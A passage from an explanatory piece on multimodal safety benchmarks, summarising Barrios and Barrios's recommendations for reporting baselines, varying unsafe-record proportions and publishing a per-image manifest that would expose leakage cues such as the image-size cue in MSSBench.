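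Evaluators should report scores with and without the shared images, along with the number of records and the balance of labels in each version. Barrios and Barrios also ask benchmark builders to report baselines without access to the scene and to test at several proportions of unsafe records. A policy benchmark can add the policy-only baseline with almost no extra work.

Finally, the benchmark needs a file with one row per image, giving its identifier, digest, perceptual hash, group, split, source and resolution. Barrios and Barrios publish the selection rule and the identifiers for each of their subsets. They also recommend listing every image's source and resolution, which would have exposed the size cue in MSSBench. Anyone training a guardrail can then compare their images with the file and remove the matches before training.
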